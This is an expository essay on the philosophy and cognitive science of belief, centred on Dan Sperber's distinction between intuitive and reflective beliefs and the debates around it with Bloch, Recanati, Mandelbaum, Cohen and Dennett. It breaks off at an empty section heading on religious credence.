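# Facts a Mind Reasons With and Beliefs It Reasons About

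## Two ways of holding something true

People hold claims true in at least two ways. They use some claims to plan and draw conclusions without considering them as claims. They hold others true while also thinking about them, for instance as something a particular person said, or as something that current evidence supports but new evidence could overturn. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have described this difference under several names. It bears on the old practical problem of why some of a person's beliefs change in response to good evidence and others do not.

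Dan Sperber, an anthropologist who turned to cognitive science, gives an influential version of this distinction in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (1997). In his example, you ask a railway employee when the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves, and he answers, "At 11:45." You first form a belief about him, that he said 11:45 and can be trusted about train times. You then believe the time itself because of that. When your traveling companion asks about the last train and you tell her it is at 11:45, you are both passing on his answer and vouching for it.

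Months later you may still remember that the last Sunday train to Oxford is at 11:45 but not that anybody told you. If you then plan a Sunday visit, you work back from 11:45 to when dinner has to end, and it doesn't occur to you that 11:45 is what a man at an information desk once told you.

### The basic terms

A representation is a state or a sign that stands for things being a certain way, so it can be right or wrong. A line about a train on a station poster is a representation, and so is what you remember about the train. Sperber's simplest example is a mouse. Its cognitive system must contain data, which represent how things are, and plans, which represent things to do. When a representation of an approaching cat enters the data, it triggers the plan to flee.

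A premise is a claim from which someone draws a conclusion. You use the train time as a premise when you combine it with the twenty-minute walk to the station and conclude that you must leave by 11:25. You also use it as a premise when you infer that a friend who reached the platform at 11:50 has missed the train. For Sperber, a representation is part of the mind's data because it can be used freely in both kinds of inference, about what to do and about what is true.

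Belief is a propositional attitude, which is a stance that someone takes toward a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses ("snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one). People can take different attitudes toward the same proposition, as when you believe that the last train is at 11:45, your companion hopes that it is, and another traveler doubts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief as, roughly, the attitude of taking something to be the case. In this technical use, the word doesn't imply uncertainty or long reflection, although "I believe it's at 11:45" often does in conversation. Taking it to be true that people have heads is therefore a belief, just as accepting a creed is.

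A metarepresentation is a representation of another representation. "The employee said that the last train is at 11:45" represents an utterance, and "my companion thinks that the last train is at 11:45" represents a thought. A metarepresentation can also represent a hypothesis regardless of who holds it, as in "the idea that the last train is at 11:45 is hard to credit". A person can have a claim in mind in this embedded form without believing it. Sperber gives the example of Mary, who does not believe the Earth is flat but thinks that Peter believes it is, that John said it is, and that the hypothesis is absurd.

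Credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). One standard way to measure it is by betting. If you think the last train is three times as likely to be at 11:45 as not, your credence in that time is 0.75, and you should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the time is right and nothing if it is wrong.

Belief revision is a change in what someone holds true, or in how firmly they hold it. Suppose you believe the last train leaves at 11:45, and then you see a new timetable that lists it at 11:15. You give up the old belief and, hopefully, the dinner plan you based on it. Formal theories give exact rules for these changes, such as the Bayesian rules for updating credences.

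### One claim, two roles

In this report, a background fact is a representation that a mind uses as a premise without considering it as a claim. A reasoned-about belief is a claim that someone holds true and also thinks about as a claim, with a source, a reason or a degree of support attached. Sperber's terms, intuitive belief and reflective belief, come with a theory of how a mind stores each. In that theory, a reflective belief depends on a surrounding context that validates it.

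When you ask at the information desk, the train time is a belief you reason about. By the time you are planning dinner around it, it has become a background fact. Its content hasn't changed, so the distinction is in the role it plays in your reasoning. The same person can hold a claim in both roles at once. On the day you asked, you could think of 11:45 both as a plain fact about the train and as what the man told you.

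Reflective beliefs can become intuitive, and intuitive beliefs can become reflective. In a 2010 post on the website Cognition and Culture, *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, and in the discussion below it, Sperber remarked that many beliefs start out reflective and become intuitive. The anthropologist Maurice Bloch replied with an example of the opposite. He routinely puts compost on his garden, but if his cabbages grow badly, he starts to wonder why, realizes he can't explain how compost helps them, and asks a biochemist friend. "Scratch an intuitive belief and it becomes reflective," he concluded. Sperber agreed, but he put the point in terms of beliefs that a person holds consciously. The restriction matters because people can't question a premise they never become aware of.

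How a person holds a belief can depend on who they are talking to. Another participant in that discussion, José-Luis Guijarro, observed that among fellow followers of the linguist Noam Chomsky, he takes an innate language organ for granted and argues from it. With someone who does not care for Chomsky's ideas, he treats the same claim as a hypothesis he has to defend. He described the difference as one between thinking with a representation and thinking about it.

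Bloch himself drew a more radical lesson from the cabbages. He argued that knowledge is always in flow, and that sorting beliefs by their analytical characteristics misses its nature. That is a fair worry about any theory that permanently assigns each belief to one category. It has less force against a distinction between roles a belief can play, because it is hard to describe what happened to Bloch's belief about compost without mentioning both roles.

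A "background fact" can be false, because the word "fact" here describes only how a mind treats a claim. If the railway moves the last train to 11:15 in the spring and you don't hear about it, you will keep planning around 11:45, just as you did when that time was correct, until you are standing on an empty platform. Sperber gives the historical example of Cosmas, a sixth-century monk who had traveled widely before he took his vows. Sperber assumes, and says that he is assuming, that Cosmas took the flatness of the Earth for granted when he thought about his past and future journeys. Cosmas later also argued that the Earth was flat, from Scripture and from the supposed absurdity of the antipodes, so he reasoned both with this false claim and about it.

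People can also keep reasoning from a premise of this kind after they stop believing it. Sperber points out that most people who know the Earth is round still need a moment's reflection to understand that an airplane could not cross the Atlantic in a straight line.

Background facts differ from both unconscious beliefs and very confident ones. Philosophers distinguish an occurrent belief, which is before the mind at the moment, from a standing or dispositional belief, which a person has even while asleep. But 11:45 is a background fact for you whether you are glancing at your watch and thinking of it or going through the rest of the week without thinking of it. You can also remember what the employee said without thinking about it at the moment.

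A person can be highly confident of a claim without taking it for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who holds one ticket in a fair lottery. Her credence that she will lose may be 0.9999, yet many people find it natural to say that she regards the result as an open question. The same person may take it for granted that her son is at school, though her credence in that is much lower.

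### What a belief is

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a belief is. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation with that content in the mind, ready for use. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describe such representations as causes. For example, your stored memory of the train time is part of what makes you get up from the dinner table. A representation counts as a belief only if you can call it up whenever you need it to draw an inference or choose a means to a goal, since you could also represent the train as leaving at 11:45 in a wish or a supposition. Philosophers use the metaphor of a "belief box" for this status. Representationalists don't need a separate record for everything a person believes. You presumably never stored the claim that the last train is not at 11:46,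 but on their view you believe it tacitly, because you can derive it at once from something you did store.

Dispositionalists take a belief to be a pattern in how someone is prone to act, feel and think. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explains the view with the example of beer in a fridge. Applied to the train, the view is that you believe the last one is at 11:45 if you tend to leave the table in time, would be surprised to find the station locked at 11:30, and readily conclude that there is time for coffee. These tendencies hold only other things being equal, since a person who is lying or acting under duress may show none of them. Feelings and silent conclusions count along with behavior, which separates the account in Schwitzgebel's earlier paper, *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), from theories based only on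 outward behavior. He supports the account by imagining aliens whose inner workings nobody knows. If one of them says there is beer in the fridge, goes there when it wants one and is surprised to find none, he thinks we should count it as a believer whatever is inside it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini, describing this family of views, compare belief to a personality trait, since no single inner state has to be what makes someone an extravert.

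On the representationalist picture, the two roles of the train time can correspond to two records, one with the content "the last Sunday train is at 11:45" and one with the content "the employee said that the last Sunday train is at 11:45". The time is a background fact for you when your planning draws directly on the first record. Whether it does depends on how your mind works internally, and there may be a definite answer even if nobody could find it out by watching you. Sperber's own account is representationalist.

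A dispositionalist can distinguish the two only by the overall pattern of a person's dispositions. A traveler who relies on the employee's word for the time will mention him if asked, waver on hearing that he started work yesterday, and check a departure board that shows a different time. A traveler who treats 11:45 as a background fact simply plans around it. Because one pattern can shade into the other, the report may not have become a background fact on any particular day in those months.

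Gradual cases like this are one of three problems that Schwitzgebel (2023) raises for representationalism in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* He also asks which of many nearly equivalent representations a person has stored, and which one causes a given action. The train example illustrates the last problem, because you would go to the station at the same minute whether you used the plain record or the record of the employee's answer. Representationalists can answer the problem of gradual cases by saying that a stored item can be easy to retrieve for one task and hard for another. As you slowly forget the employee, you could be losing access to a record that is either there or not. The problem about causes is harder to dismiss. It makes behavior on an ordinary Sunday poor evidence for which role a claim is playing, so the way to find out is to look at what happens when something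 goes wrong.

Schwitzgebel thinks the two views can be reconciled, but only in part. He allows that a dispositionalist can accept that stored representations explain a believer's dispositions, and deny only that they are what makes her a believer. If the representations and dispositions occur together in ordinary human cases, he says, that dispute may be minor. But he suspects that minds do not literally store and retrieve contents as simple as "there's beer in the fridge", and that the actual process is far more complicated. Someone who wants to know how beliefs change can still speak of storage without settling the matter, as long as what they call a stored record corresponds to some difference in how the person would react.

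### Where new evidence can reach

Suppose you read that the employee at that information desk had been working from an out-of-date timetable. On the day you asked him, you would doubt the time he gave you, because you believed it on his word. Months later, you could read the same news and go on planning around 11:45, because you no longer remember that the time came from him. A current timetable on the station wall would correct you in either case if you looked at it, but you have little reason to look once you take the time as plain fact.

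How far a correction spreads also depends on how the mind stores its beliefs. Some philosophers think mental representations are, or can be, like maps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of moving a mountain farther north on a map, which automatically changes its distance from the coast. If the representations are more like sentences, the person needs to make a further inference to reach each such consequence, and may never make it.

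Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe a related disagreement about how the mind stores beliefs. In one model, all of a person's beliefs form a single web, and changing any one can alter the whole web. In the other, the mind keeps beliefs in separate fragments, so a person can update one belief without changing logically related ones, and different fragments may hold copies of the same belief. If the second model is right, you could learn that the employee was wrong, stop trusting what he told you, and still have a plain "11:45" elsewhere in memory that you use the next time you plan a Sunday.

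Not every change of belief comes from weighing evidence. In revision by argument, a person changes her belief by reasoning about a claim. But someone who has twice missed the last train may start leaving earlier out of habit, before she has thought about the timetable, and her new expectation about the train doesn't come from an argument. If a mind reasons with some of its representations and about others, which of them can new evidence affect, and how?

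## Sperber's account: stored data and beliefs about claims

Sperber came to his distinction through a problem in anthropology. In August 1969, while he was doing fieldwork among the Dorze of southern Ethiopia, an old man named Filate asked him to kill a dragon that lived at most two days' walk away. It was golden all over, with a heart of gold and a single horn on the nape of its neck. Filate was neither senile nor drunk, and Sperber respected him. Sperber wanted to know how a sensible man could believe that such an animal lived nearby.

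Many anthropologists would have answered with relativism, the view that people of different cultures live in different worlds, so a belief that looks absurd in ours may be rational in theirs. Sperber argued in a 1982 paper on apparently irrational beliefs that reports of such beliefs leave out how the believer holds them. He guessed that a trader had told Filate about the dragon on a market day, and that Filate was repeating what dragon hunters had reportedly said. Sperber admitted that he would never know what Filate had been thinking, so the story illustrates his theory but isn't evidence for it.

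The 1982 paper distinguishes how a person holds a claim from how well she understands it. Sperber calls a content propositional if the believer knows, well enough for ordinary purposes, what would make it true or false, and semi-propositional if she only half understands it. A half-understood claim is like an address without a street number, which narrows the search but doesn't identify the house. In a 2010 post on Cognition and Culture, Sperber combined this distinction with his two ways of believing to get four possible kinds of belief. He thinks one of the four never occurs, because nobody holds a half-understood claim as a plain fact. Joan's belief that coal burns can therefore be intuitive, but Bill's belief that he has a guardian angel can't be, and neither can his belief that a budget deficit is bad, since he knows little economics.

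### The data-base

Sperber compares the word "belief" to "jade", which covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike but differ in chemical structure. "Belief" likewise covers two psychological kinds that look similar from outside. The more basic kind consists of whatever is in the data-base, a part of the mind defined by what it does, which need not be a particular place in the brain. A creature acts on anything in the data-base, without restriction, as if it represented how things actually are.

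A record counts as a belief because of where it is stored, so it needs no label marking it as true. A label reading "I believe that" would help only if you also believed the labeled record, which would then need its own label, and so on. You can therefore hold a data-base belief without reflecting, or even being able to reflect, on how you came by it. Sperber adds that this is often reasonable. If you trust your perception and memory, and they put something in your data-base, that is a good reason to treat it as data.

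People also suppose things, guess them, doubt them and make them up. Sperber finds it quite plausible that the mind has a separate store for desires, but much less so that it has separate stores for suppositions and guesses, because the ability to represent representations can already account for these attitudes. Someone who has "it is doubtful that the devil exists" in her data-base thereby doubts that the devil exists. If she has "everybody knows that real truffles are expensive", she is thereby of the opinion that they are. She treats both sentences as plain data, and the words around the claim inside each one determine her attitude to it. Changing those words can give any attitude from conviction to disbelief. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a conference volume on metarepresentation, Sperber calls this ability extremely rare among animals and says its extent in other primates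 is still in dispute.

The surrounding words also insulate the claim. Mary, who thinks that Peter believes the Earth is flat, has the claim in her data-base without treating it as data. She can still reason with it, in a procedure that Sperber sets out step by step:

1. She copies "the Earth is flat" out of her belief about Peter and into a temporary workspace.
2. She adds a premise of her own, that flat things are not spherical.
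3. She derives "the Earth is not spherical".
4. She puts the result back in its context and stores "Peter believes that the Earth is not spherical".

If Mary skipped the last step, she would end up with a false belief about the Earth instead of a reasonable one about Peter. (Strictly, her conclusion also assumes that Peter can take this small inferential step himself.)

Some beliefs place a claim inside a context that gives reason to accept it. Sperber writes such a belief as V(R), where R is a representation and V is a validating context. In the train example, R is "the last Sunday train to Oxford is at 11:45" and V is "the railway employee, who is to be trusted on such matters, said that...". V can also be a memory ("I remember that, the day we first met, it was raining"), evidence ("there are indubitable signs that someone has been searching the house"), or a proof, none of which needs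 a speaker.

Sperber derives reflective beliefs from two assumptions he considers uncontroversial: people can hold representations as beliefs, and they can represent representations. It follows that they can have beliefs about representations, and some of these beliefs will imply that the representation is true. When a person holds such a belief, V(R), as plain data, V(R) as a whole is a background fact for her, and R is a belief she reasons about. So while you treat 11:45 as something the employee said, you take it for granted that he said it and that he can be trusted.

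### Does a trusted claim always become a plain fact?

Sperber anticipates the objection that if you believe the employee, you immediately take the train time out of "he said that..." and store it without that context, so a reflective belief is only a stage on the way to an ordinary one. Behind this objection is a thesis he calls disquotational incontinence, which holds that whenever a claim occurs in a validating context, the mind automatically takes it out and stores it in the data-base. He grants that people often do this, and that you may well have done it with the train time. But to get rid of reflective beliefs, a critic has to show that people always do it, and that when someone holds a claim both ways, her behavior always comes from the copy without the context.

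Sperber first argues that the burden of proof is on the critic. Doubting a claim, disbelieving it and granting it for the sake of argument are all attitudes toward representations, and none of them involves storing the claim as fact. Reflective belief is one more such attitude, so anyone who denies that it exists must posit an extra mechanism that removes vouched-for claims from their contexts. He then gives the critic a good reply. If you understand a context as vouching for a claim R, you are presumably disposed to infer R from it spontaneously, and Sperber is willing to count anything you would spontaneously infer from an intuitive belief as intuitive too. R would then seem to be an intuitive belief, so Sperber needs a case where you can't make the inference.

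Sperber earlier argued that a well-designed mind would keep half-understood claims separate from the facts it reasons with. If someone stored such a claim as plain fact and used it freely in inference, contradictions could arise without her noticing. Sperber still finds this argument reasonable but admits that it isn't compelling, because the human mind might be badly designed in this respect and store such claims as facts anyway.

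The 1997 argument depends on what a mind is able to store, so it doesn't need an assumption about good design. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can have a claim in her data-base only if she can express it with the concepts she has.
2. At any given time, her stock of concepts is limited.
3. She can nevertheless think about a claim that goes beyond this stock, by putting the unfamiliar part in a mental equivalent of quotation marks.
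4. She can have good reason to think that a claim of this sort is true, for example because a trusted teacher said it.
5. She is then willing to assert the claim and agree with others who do, which is what people ordinarily call believing it.
6. So she believes a claim that she cannot store as a plain fact, and disquotational incontinence is false.

Sperber's main example is a girl called Lisa, whose science teacher says that there are millions of suns in the universe. Lisa trusts him, but until now she has understood "Sun" as the name of a single object. She can form the plain beliefs that the teacher said there are millions of "suns" and that there are millions of Sun-like things. She can also believe that there are millions of "suns", whatever he means by the word. She can't yet store the claim he actually made, because she doesn't have the concept. Still, she will now say that there are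 millions of suns, and she can work out from this that there are many, for instance, so she isn't just repeating sounds, as she might with a Latin formula.

Bob hears from his Sunday school teacher that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. Unlike Lisa, he knows every word, but he can't get a complete meaning from them together. His plain beliefs are that the teacher said it and that it must be true, whatever it means. Bob is still a sincere believer, and he says that he is.

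These cases refute the universal thesis, provided that Lisa's and Bob's attitudes count as belief. They don't refute a narrower thesis, that people automatically store any vouched-for claim they fully understand, such as the train time. Sperber suggests that many well-understood beliefs, especially scientific ones, are also reflective, but Lisa's and Bob's cases don't show this. His other evidence is your answer to your traveling companion, which he thinks is best seen as speaking on the employee's authority. A critic could reply that you would have said the same words if you had been using a plain copy.

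### Thinking with a concept and thinking about it

The argument about limited concepts led Sperber to divide concepts as well as beliefs. When you see leaves under a bare tree, you believe at once that the tree has lost its leaves. When you see your friend Martha frown, you believe that she is worried about something. These beliefs contain intuitive concepts, meaning ones that perception and spontaneous inference can use directly. Such beliefs can also come from other people. If someone you trust tells you that Martha is frowning, you get experience by proxy, since you could have formed the same belief had you been there.

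Someone who knows what a prime factor is may still be able to see that the prime factors of 9139 are 13, 19 and 37 only by calculating. Sperber calls concepts like that of a prime factor reflective. People learn them from explicit theories, which specify what they mean and what follows from them, and then apply them deliberately. He says that scientists can think with many of their concepts only by thinking about them. In his account, reflective concepts can occur only in reflective beliefs. So a belief can be reflective because its subject matter takes work, even when the believer understands it completely.

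Whether a concept is intuitive depends on the person. A chess beginner has to go through the alternative moves one by one to establish that a king and two knights are not enough to force a checkmate, while an expert may simply see it. A concept can also become more or less intuitive during a person's life. Most adults once had to think hard about whether a number was odd or even, but no longer do. Conversely, a student may lose her intuitive grasp of weight, at least in the classroom, when she learns to distinguish weight from mass.

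In the Cognition and Culture post, Sperber describes a child whose teacher tells her that there are negative numbers. They don't fit her idea of numbers, but she accepts them on the teacher's authority. After many exercises she becomes less uncertain, until she treats negative numbers as plain fact. The reflective attitude let her keep the information before she knew how to use it. The example also shows that practice can turn a claim into a background fact without the person forgetting who told her.

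It is an open question how many concepts can make this transition. A radical empiricist would say that any concept can with enough use, just as tying shoelaces becomes automatic. A radical nativist would say that only concepts within an innate range can. Sperber leans toward nativism but expects the truth to be somewhere in between, and he calls the matter speculative. His argument requires only that, at any given moment, some of a person's concepts are not intuitive.

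The validating context of a claim can also change while its content stays the same. A student may first believe a theorem because her teacher vouches for it, and later because she understands the proof. Mathematicians went through a similar change with Fermat's last theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in nonzero whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Before the proof in 1994, they were surer of it than people are of most empirical beliefs, but they believed it as a very well supported conjecture. Now they believe it as a theorem, so they can use it as a premise in proving new theorems.

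Mathematicians use Fermat's last theorem as a premise, but their belief in it is still reflective because they are fully aware that it is a theorem and that a proof exists. Being used as a premise is therefore not enough to make a belief a background fact. People use a background fact in any inference it fits, without needing such awareness. The theorem also shows that certainty doesn't determine a belief's role, because mathematicians hardly doubted the claim before it was proved but needed the proof to build on it.

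### When a source loses its authority

On this account, discrediting a source affects an embedded claim differently from a plain copy of it. Suppose you hold the train time only as something the railway employee said. Learning that he was using an out-of-date timetable directly undermines the part of the record that supports the time. Your belief in the time consisted in having that supporting context, so it disappears without any further step.

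A plain copy of the time doesn't mention the employee, so discrediting him doesn't remove it. To remove it, you have to remember that it came from him and realize that you have no other reason to believe it.

Sperber doesn't state this consequence in the 1997 paper or discuss what happens to a plain copy when its source turns out to be unreliable. He says that you can still remember the time after you have forgotten the employee, and that people can use intuitive beliefs without recalling what they inferred them from. The consequence follows from his account if storing a claim plainly leaves no working link to its source. That is a natural reading of "plain", but his argument doesn't require it. A mind that kept such links could follow them from the discredited employee to the stored time and remove it.

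A person can also hold a reflective belief without remembering its source. The psychologist György Gergely questioned whether remembering was required in *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice*, a 2010 contribution to the same website, noting that young children are notoriously bad at reporting where their beliefs came from. Sperber replied in the comments that you need only keep believing that the source, whoever it was, had authority. The validating context can be as vague as "it is said that..." or "the wisdom of the elders". Gergely had suggested that the mind might have a special format for such beliefs, with a built-in mark that their justification lies with others. Sperber thought ordinary embedding could serve the same purpose without one, though he did not claim a decisive argument.

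His answer implies that a correction won't always give you reason to doubt a claim. If you remember only that someone reliable told you 11:45, you are still treating the time as a claim, but news about one particular employee gives you no reason to doubt it. If your context is that everybody says so, discrediting one person hardly weakens the claim. And people often have several contexts for one claim. The monk Cosmas defended the flat Earth both from Scripture and by argument, so refuting his argument about the antipodes would still have left his defense from Scripture.

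### Bloch and Recanati on half-understood beliefs

Maurice Bloch disagrees with Sperber mainly about religious beliefs, which Bloch takes to be typically intuitive. He holds that for the Zande of Central Africa, witches are as obviously part of the surroundings as cows are. Sperber replied on Cognition and Culture that a belief can be completely familiar and self-evident without being intuitive in his sense. The Zande accept claims about witches on the authority of divination, and they accept divination on the authority of the diviners. Their beliefs about cows don't rest on authority in this way. Bloch denies this difference.

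The two also discussed Bloch's conversations with the Zafimaniry of Madagascar. When he asked villagers whether animals think, they gave sensible arguments and agreed that animals do. When he asked whether trees think, or people who are asleep or dead, they couldn't reconcile what their rituals implied with what they had just argued, and they left the matter open. Sperber thought the villagers had reached claims that they accepted on authority and only half understood. The philosopher Ophelia Deroy asked how one could distinguish this from caution about a claim they fully understood. Sperber agreed that you can't tell just from what people say, or leave unsaid, how they understand and believe something, which makes the villagers' silence weak evidence for either interpretation.

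Bloch likened putting compost on his cabbages to pouring a little rum on the ground for the ancestors before drinking. Sperber thought compost a poor example, because he had always been aware of deferring to other gardeners when he used it himself, and he proposed watering plants instead. Gardeners who hear of a society with the same climate where nobody waters plants will be puzzled or refuse to believe it, and will expect the plants there to do badly. But people who pour rum for the ancestors won't be especially surprised to hear of a society where nobody does, or conclude that misfortune must follow.

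This is the closest the exchange comes to a test, but Sperber predicted the reactions and had not measured them. The rum pourers might also be calm because they take it as plain fact that ancestors care only about their own descendants. A study would have to rule that out to support Sperber, perhaps by asking the pourers about a neighbor who shares their ancestors and has stopped pouring.

Bloch argues more broadly that people always live with half-understood ideas, so ideas about ancestors are nothing special. Sperber answered that nobody would survive for long that way, because cognition is useful only if it provides a lot of plain information about the environment. He also distinguished half-understanding a concept from lacking a philosophical analysis of it. Philosophers have devised cases that make knowledge hard to define, such as a person who reads the correct time from a stopped clock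 that happens to be right. People who have never heard of such cases still use the word "know" competently when they decide whom to trust.

François Recanati, a philosopher of language, disagreed with Sperber on two points. He argued that what a person like Lisa accepts does have a definite meaning, and that her acceptance is the same kind of attitude as plain belief. Recanati has also proposed a "deferential operator", an element of thought that leaves the interpretation of a word to somebody else. If Lisa's "sun" works like this, it means whatever her teacher means by it, and her belief is as definite as his.

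Sperber and Recanati disagree less about Lisa than it seems. Sperber already grants her a plain belief that there are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by the word. They still disagree about whether this is the same as her belief that there are millions of suns. One of Sperber's own examples, from 1982, seems to favor Recanati. A man hears on the news that stagflation has become the main problem of Western economies, but he isn't sure whether the word means a stagnant inflation or inflation combined with stagnation. Suppose the journalist meant the combination and was wrong, while there really is a stagnant inflation. Sperber says that the man's belief was then wrong too, as one would expect if the man had borrowed the journalist's meaning along with the word.

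Bob is a harder case for Recanati because there may be no definite meaning for him to borrow. If the Trinity is a mystery beyond human understanding, as the church teaches, then Bob's teacher only half understands it too, and so does whoever taught her. A critic could say that Bob doesn't believe the doctrine. Sperber replies that a great many of the beliefs anthropologists and historians study would then no longer count as beliefs, and that excluding them would explain nothing further.

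The disagreement about Lisa affects how her beliefs can change. If Recanati is right, she can store the teacher's claim as a plain belief with a borrowed word in it, and keep it after she stops trusting him. On Sperber's view, she can keep a plain belief about Sun-like things, but the claim about suns needs a context that validates it. On either view she can infer little from the claim because, as Sperber put it in the discussion with Gergely, an inference that uses a half-understood premise is likely to stall. For example, Lisa can't work out whether another sun would look like a disk in the sky or a point of light until she knows what a sun is.

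### One data-base or many?

Sperber describes a single data-base whose contents a person can use freely in any inference. In *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), the philosophers Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments rather than in a single web. They accept talk of a "belief box" as a convenient way of saying that a mental state counts as a belief because of what it does. On their model, a person automatically notices a contradiction between two beliefs only when both are in the same fragment.

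Bendaña and Mandelbaum point out that even the philosopher David Lewis, a very careful reasoner, reported having held inconsistent beliefs about the directions of streets and railroads in Princeton. They also cite an experiment by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, who asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them again either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess alone, and averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum reason that if people had used everything they knew the first time, a second guess should only have added error. They conclude that the two guesses came from different fragments.

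A defender of a single store could say that people draw a fresh, incomplete sample from it each time, so the errors in two guesses partly cancel out. Bendaña and Mandelbaum anticipate something like this when they say that, for their purposes, there is no important difference between two databases and one that only ever gives access to half its contents. Their thesis therefore concerns what a person can reach at a given moment, which makes it easier to defend and less of a threat to Sperber.

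Sperber's distinction still holds in this modest form. Within any fragment, a claim can be stored plainly or inside a context, and Lisa can't store the teacher's claim plainly in any of them. But we have to give up the idea that plain claims are available to every inference. His earlier argument from caution is also weaker, because if people regularly hold contradictory beliefs that they fully understand, keeping half-understood claims separate protects them less than he supposed. He had already said in 1982, though, that total consistency was an unrealistic goal, and that a rational person need check a factual belief only against closely related ones.

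Fragmentation makes correction even harder. News about the employee may be stored in a fragment unrelated to your travel plans, where it won't affect even the embedded record of what he told you. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also accept, on experimental evidence, that people at first believe every claim they understand and can reject it only afterward. If that is right, the mind is even less selective than Sperber's critic assumed, since even claims that nobody vouches for become beliefs.

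### Reasons and intuitions about them

Sperber moved away from the picture of a unified mind. In *Intuitive and Reflective Inferences* (2009), he and the psychologist Hugo Mercier assume that the mind is "massively modular", meaning that it consists largely of specialized mechanisms. They extend his distinction between kinds of belief to kinds of inference. Psychologists had commonly divided thinking into two systems using a list of contrasts, such as fast and slow or automatic and controlled. Sperber and Mercier find this list vague and instead distinguish intuitive inference from reflective inference, or reasoning proper. They explain reasoning by mechanisms that work on representations of representations.

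They also propose that reasoning mainly serves to produce and evaluate arguments in communication with other people, and that helping individuals to think alone is secondary. Sperber had raised a similar possibility in the earlier conference volume, that humans have an evolved ability for argument that serves to persuade others and avoid being deceived. This proposal is compatible with people also reasoning alone, as you do when you check your own sums.

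In their later joint work, Mercier and Sperber describe reasoning as a kind of intuition about reasons. Suppose your companion tells you that the man at the information desk started work yesterday. You see at once that this is a reason to be less sure of 11:45. You don't infer this from a general principle about new employees, although you could probably come up with one if she challenged you. You would then have to see, just as directly, that the principle supports your conclusion.

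This changes the contrast Sperber drew in 1997, when he said that spontaneous inference doesn't produce the kind of arguments that support scientific beliefs. On the later view, you may have to work through a long proof deliberately, but you accept the reason at each step because it strikes you as good. A person who revises a belief by argument therefore relies on judgments about reasons that she isn't questioning at that moment. And if reasoning is mainly for exchanges with others, people will examine their beliefs most often when somebody disagrees with them or asks how they know. Someone who always plans her Sundays alone could go for years without being asked about the last train.

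## How the distinction differs from acceptance, opinion, religious credence and tacit knowledge

Philosophers and psychologists divide what people hold true in several other ways, and some of the results look much like background facts and reasoned-about beliefs. Five cases help to tell these divisions apart:

- An English speaker hears "Ann thinks Sue admires herself" and understands at once that "herself" means Sue. She is following a rule about what "herself" can refer to, but she has never stated it and probably couldn't.
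- A lawyer argues in court from the premise that her client is innocent. Privately, she thinks he probably did it.
- A churchgoer believes in the Trinity, as Sperber's Bob does, without being able to explain it.
- Someone who knows that the Earth is round pictures a plane crossing the Atlantic in a straight line.
- You remember that the last Sunday train leaves at 11:45 but not who told you.

### Premises adopted for a purpose

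The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). In his account, you believe something if you are disposed to feel that it is true when you consider the matter, whether or not you are willing to act on it. You accept something if you adopt a policy of using it as a premise, whether or not it feels true. Belief is involuntary and ranges from an inkling to a feeling of certainty, while acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. Someone who accepts premises also has to accept whatever she sees follows from them, but she can believe each premise and still not feel that the conclusion is true.

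Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should state what the jurors believe or what they accept. Suppose the judge excludes a confession that the jurors have already heard. They can't make themselves stop feeling sure that the defendant did it, but they can leave the confession out of their reasoning and refuse to accept his guilt.

The lawyer accepts her client's innocence without believing it. She still reasons from it in earnest. If he wasn't in the house, somebody else had a key, so she sends an investigator to find out who. In this respect her premise works like a background fact, but it isn't one, because she adopted it deliberately and knows that the prosecution disputes it. It isn't a reasoned-about belief either, because she doesn't believe it.

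Someone can have a reasoned-about belief without accepting it, as when a juror is sure of the defendant's guilt because of the confession. A mathematician who builds on a proved theorem both has such a belief and accepts it.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, drew a similar contrast in the same year but emphasized context. *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (Van Leeuwen, 2014) quotes him describing beliefs as the "default cognitive background" for deliberation and planning. This background stays the same across contexts, but people adjust it for a particular practical purpose by changing what they take for granted. A builder drawing up a budget may assume that every contractor will charge the top of his estimate. If a friend offers her a bet on the final cost, she goes back to what she really expects.

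Bratman's default background contains more than background facts. On the day you ask the railway employee, you rely on 11:45 in any context where the last train matters, so the time is part of your default background even while you think of it as something he told you. A person can also treat something outside her default background as a background fact. After hours of working on the budget, the builder may stop noticing that the high prices are only an assumption and, until she closes the file, reason from them as she would from plain facts.

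### Committing oneself to a sentence

Daniel Dennett's distinction between belief and opinion is closer to the distinction between background facts and beliefs that are reasoned about. In *How to Change Your Mind*, a 1978 essay that builds on work by the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, Dennett treats beliefs as states that explain and predict what a creature does, so a dog can have them. An opinion is a commitment to the truth of a sentence, so only a creature with language can have one. For Dennett, changing your mind means changing your opinions, and your beliefs may not follow. A person can conclude, sincerely and on good evidence, that "this spider is harmless" is true and still be unable to put her hand in its tank.

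An opinion is already in a form that people can question and defend. The distinction also fits the case of the churchgoer and the Trinity, because he endorses the sentence stating the doctrine but can do so little with its content that he may have hardly any corresponding belief.

Still, people often endorse a sentence without considering whether it is true. If your companion asks you months later when the last train leaves, you will say "11:45" and stand by it. You then have an opinion in Dennett's sense, but you haven't wondered where you got that time. Putting a background fact into words makes it easier to examine but doesn't attach a source or reason to it.

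### Factual belief and religious credence

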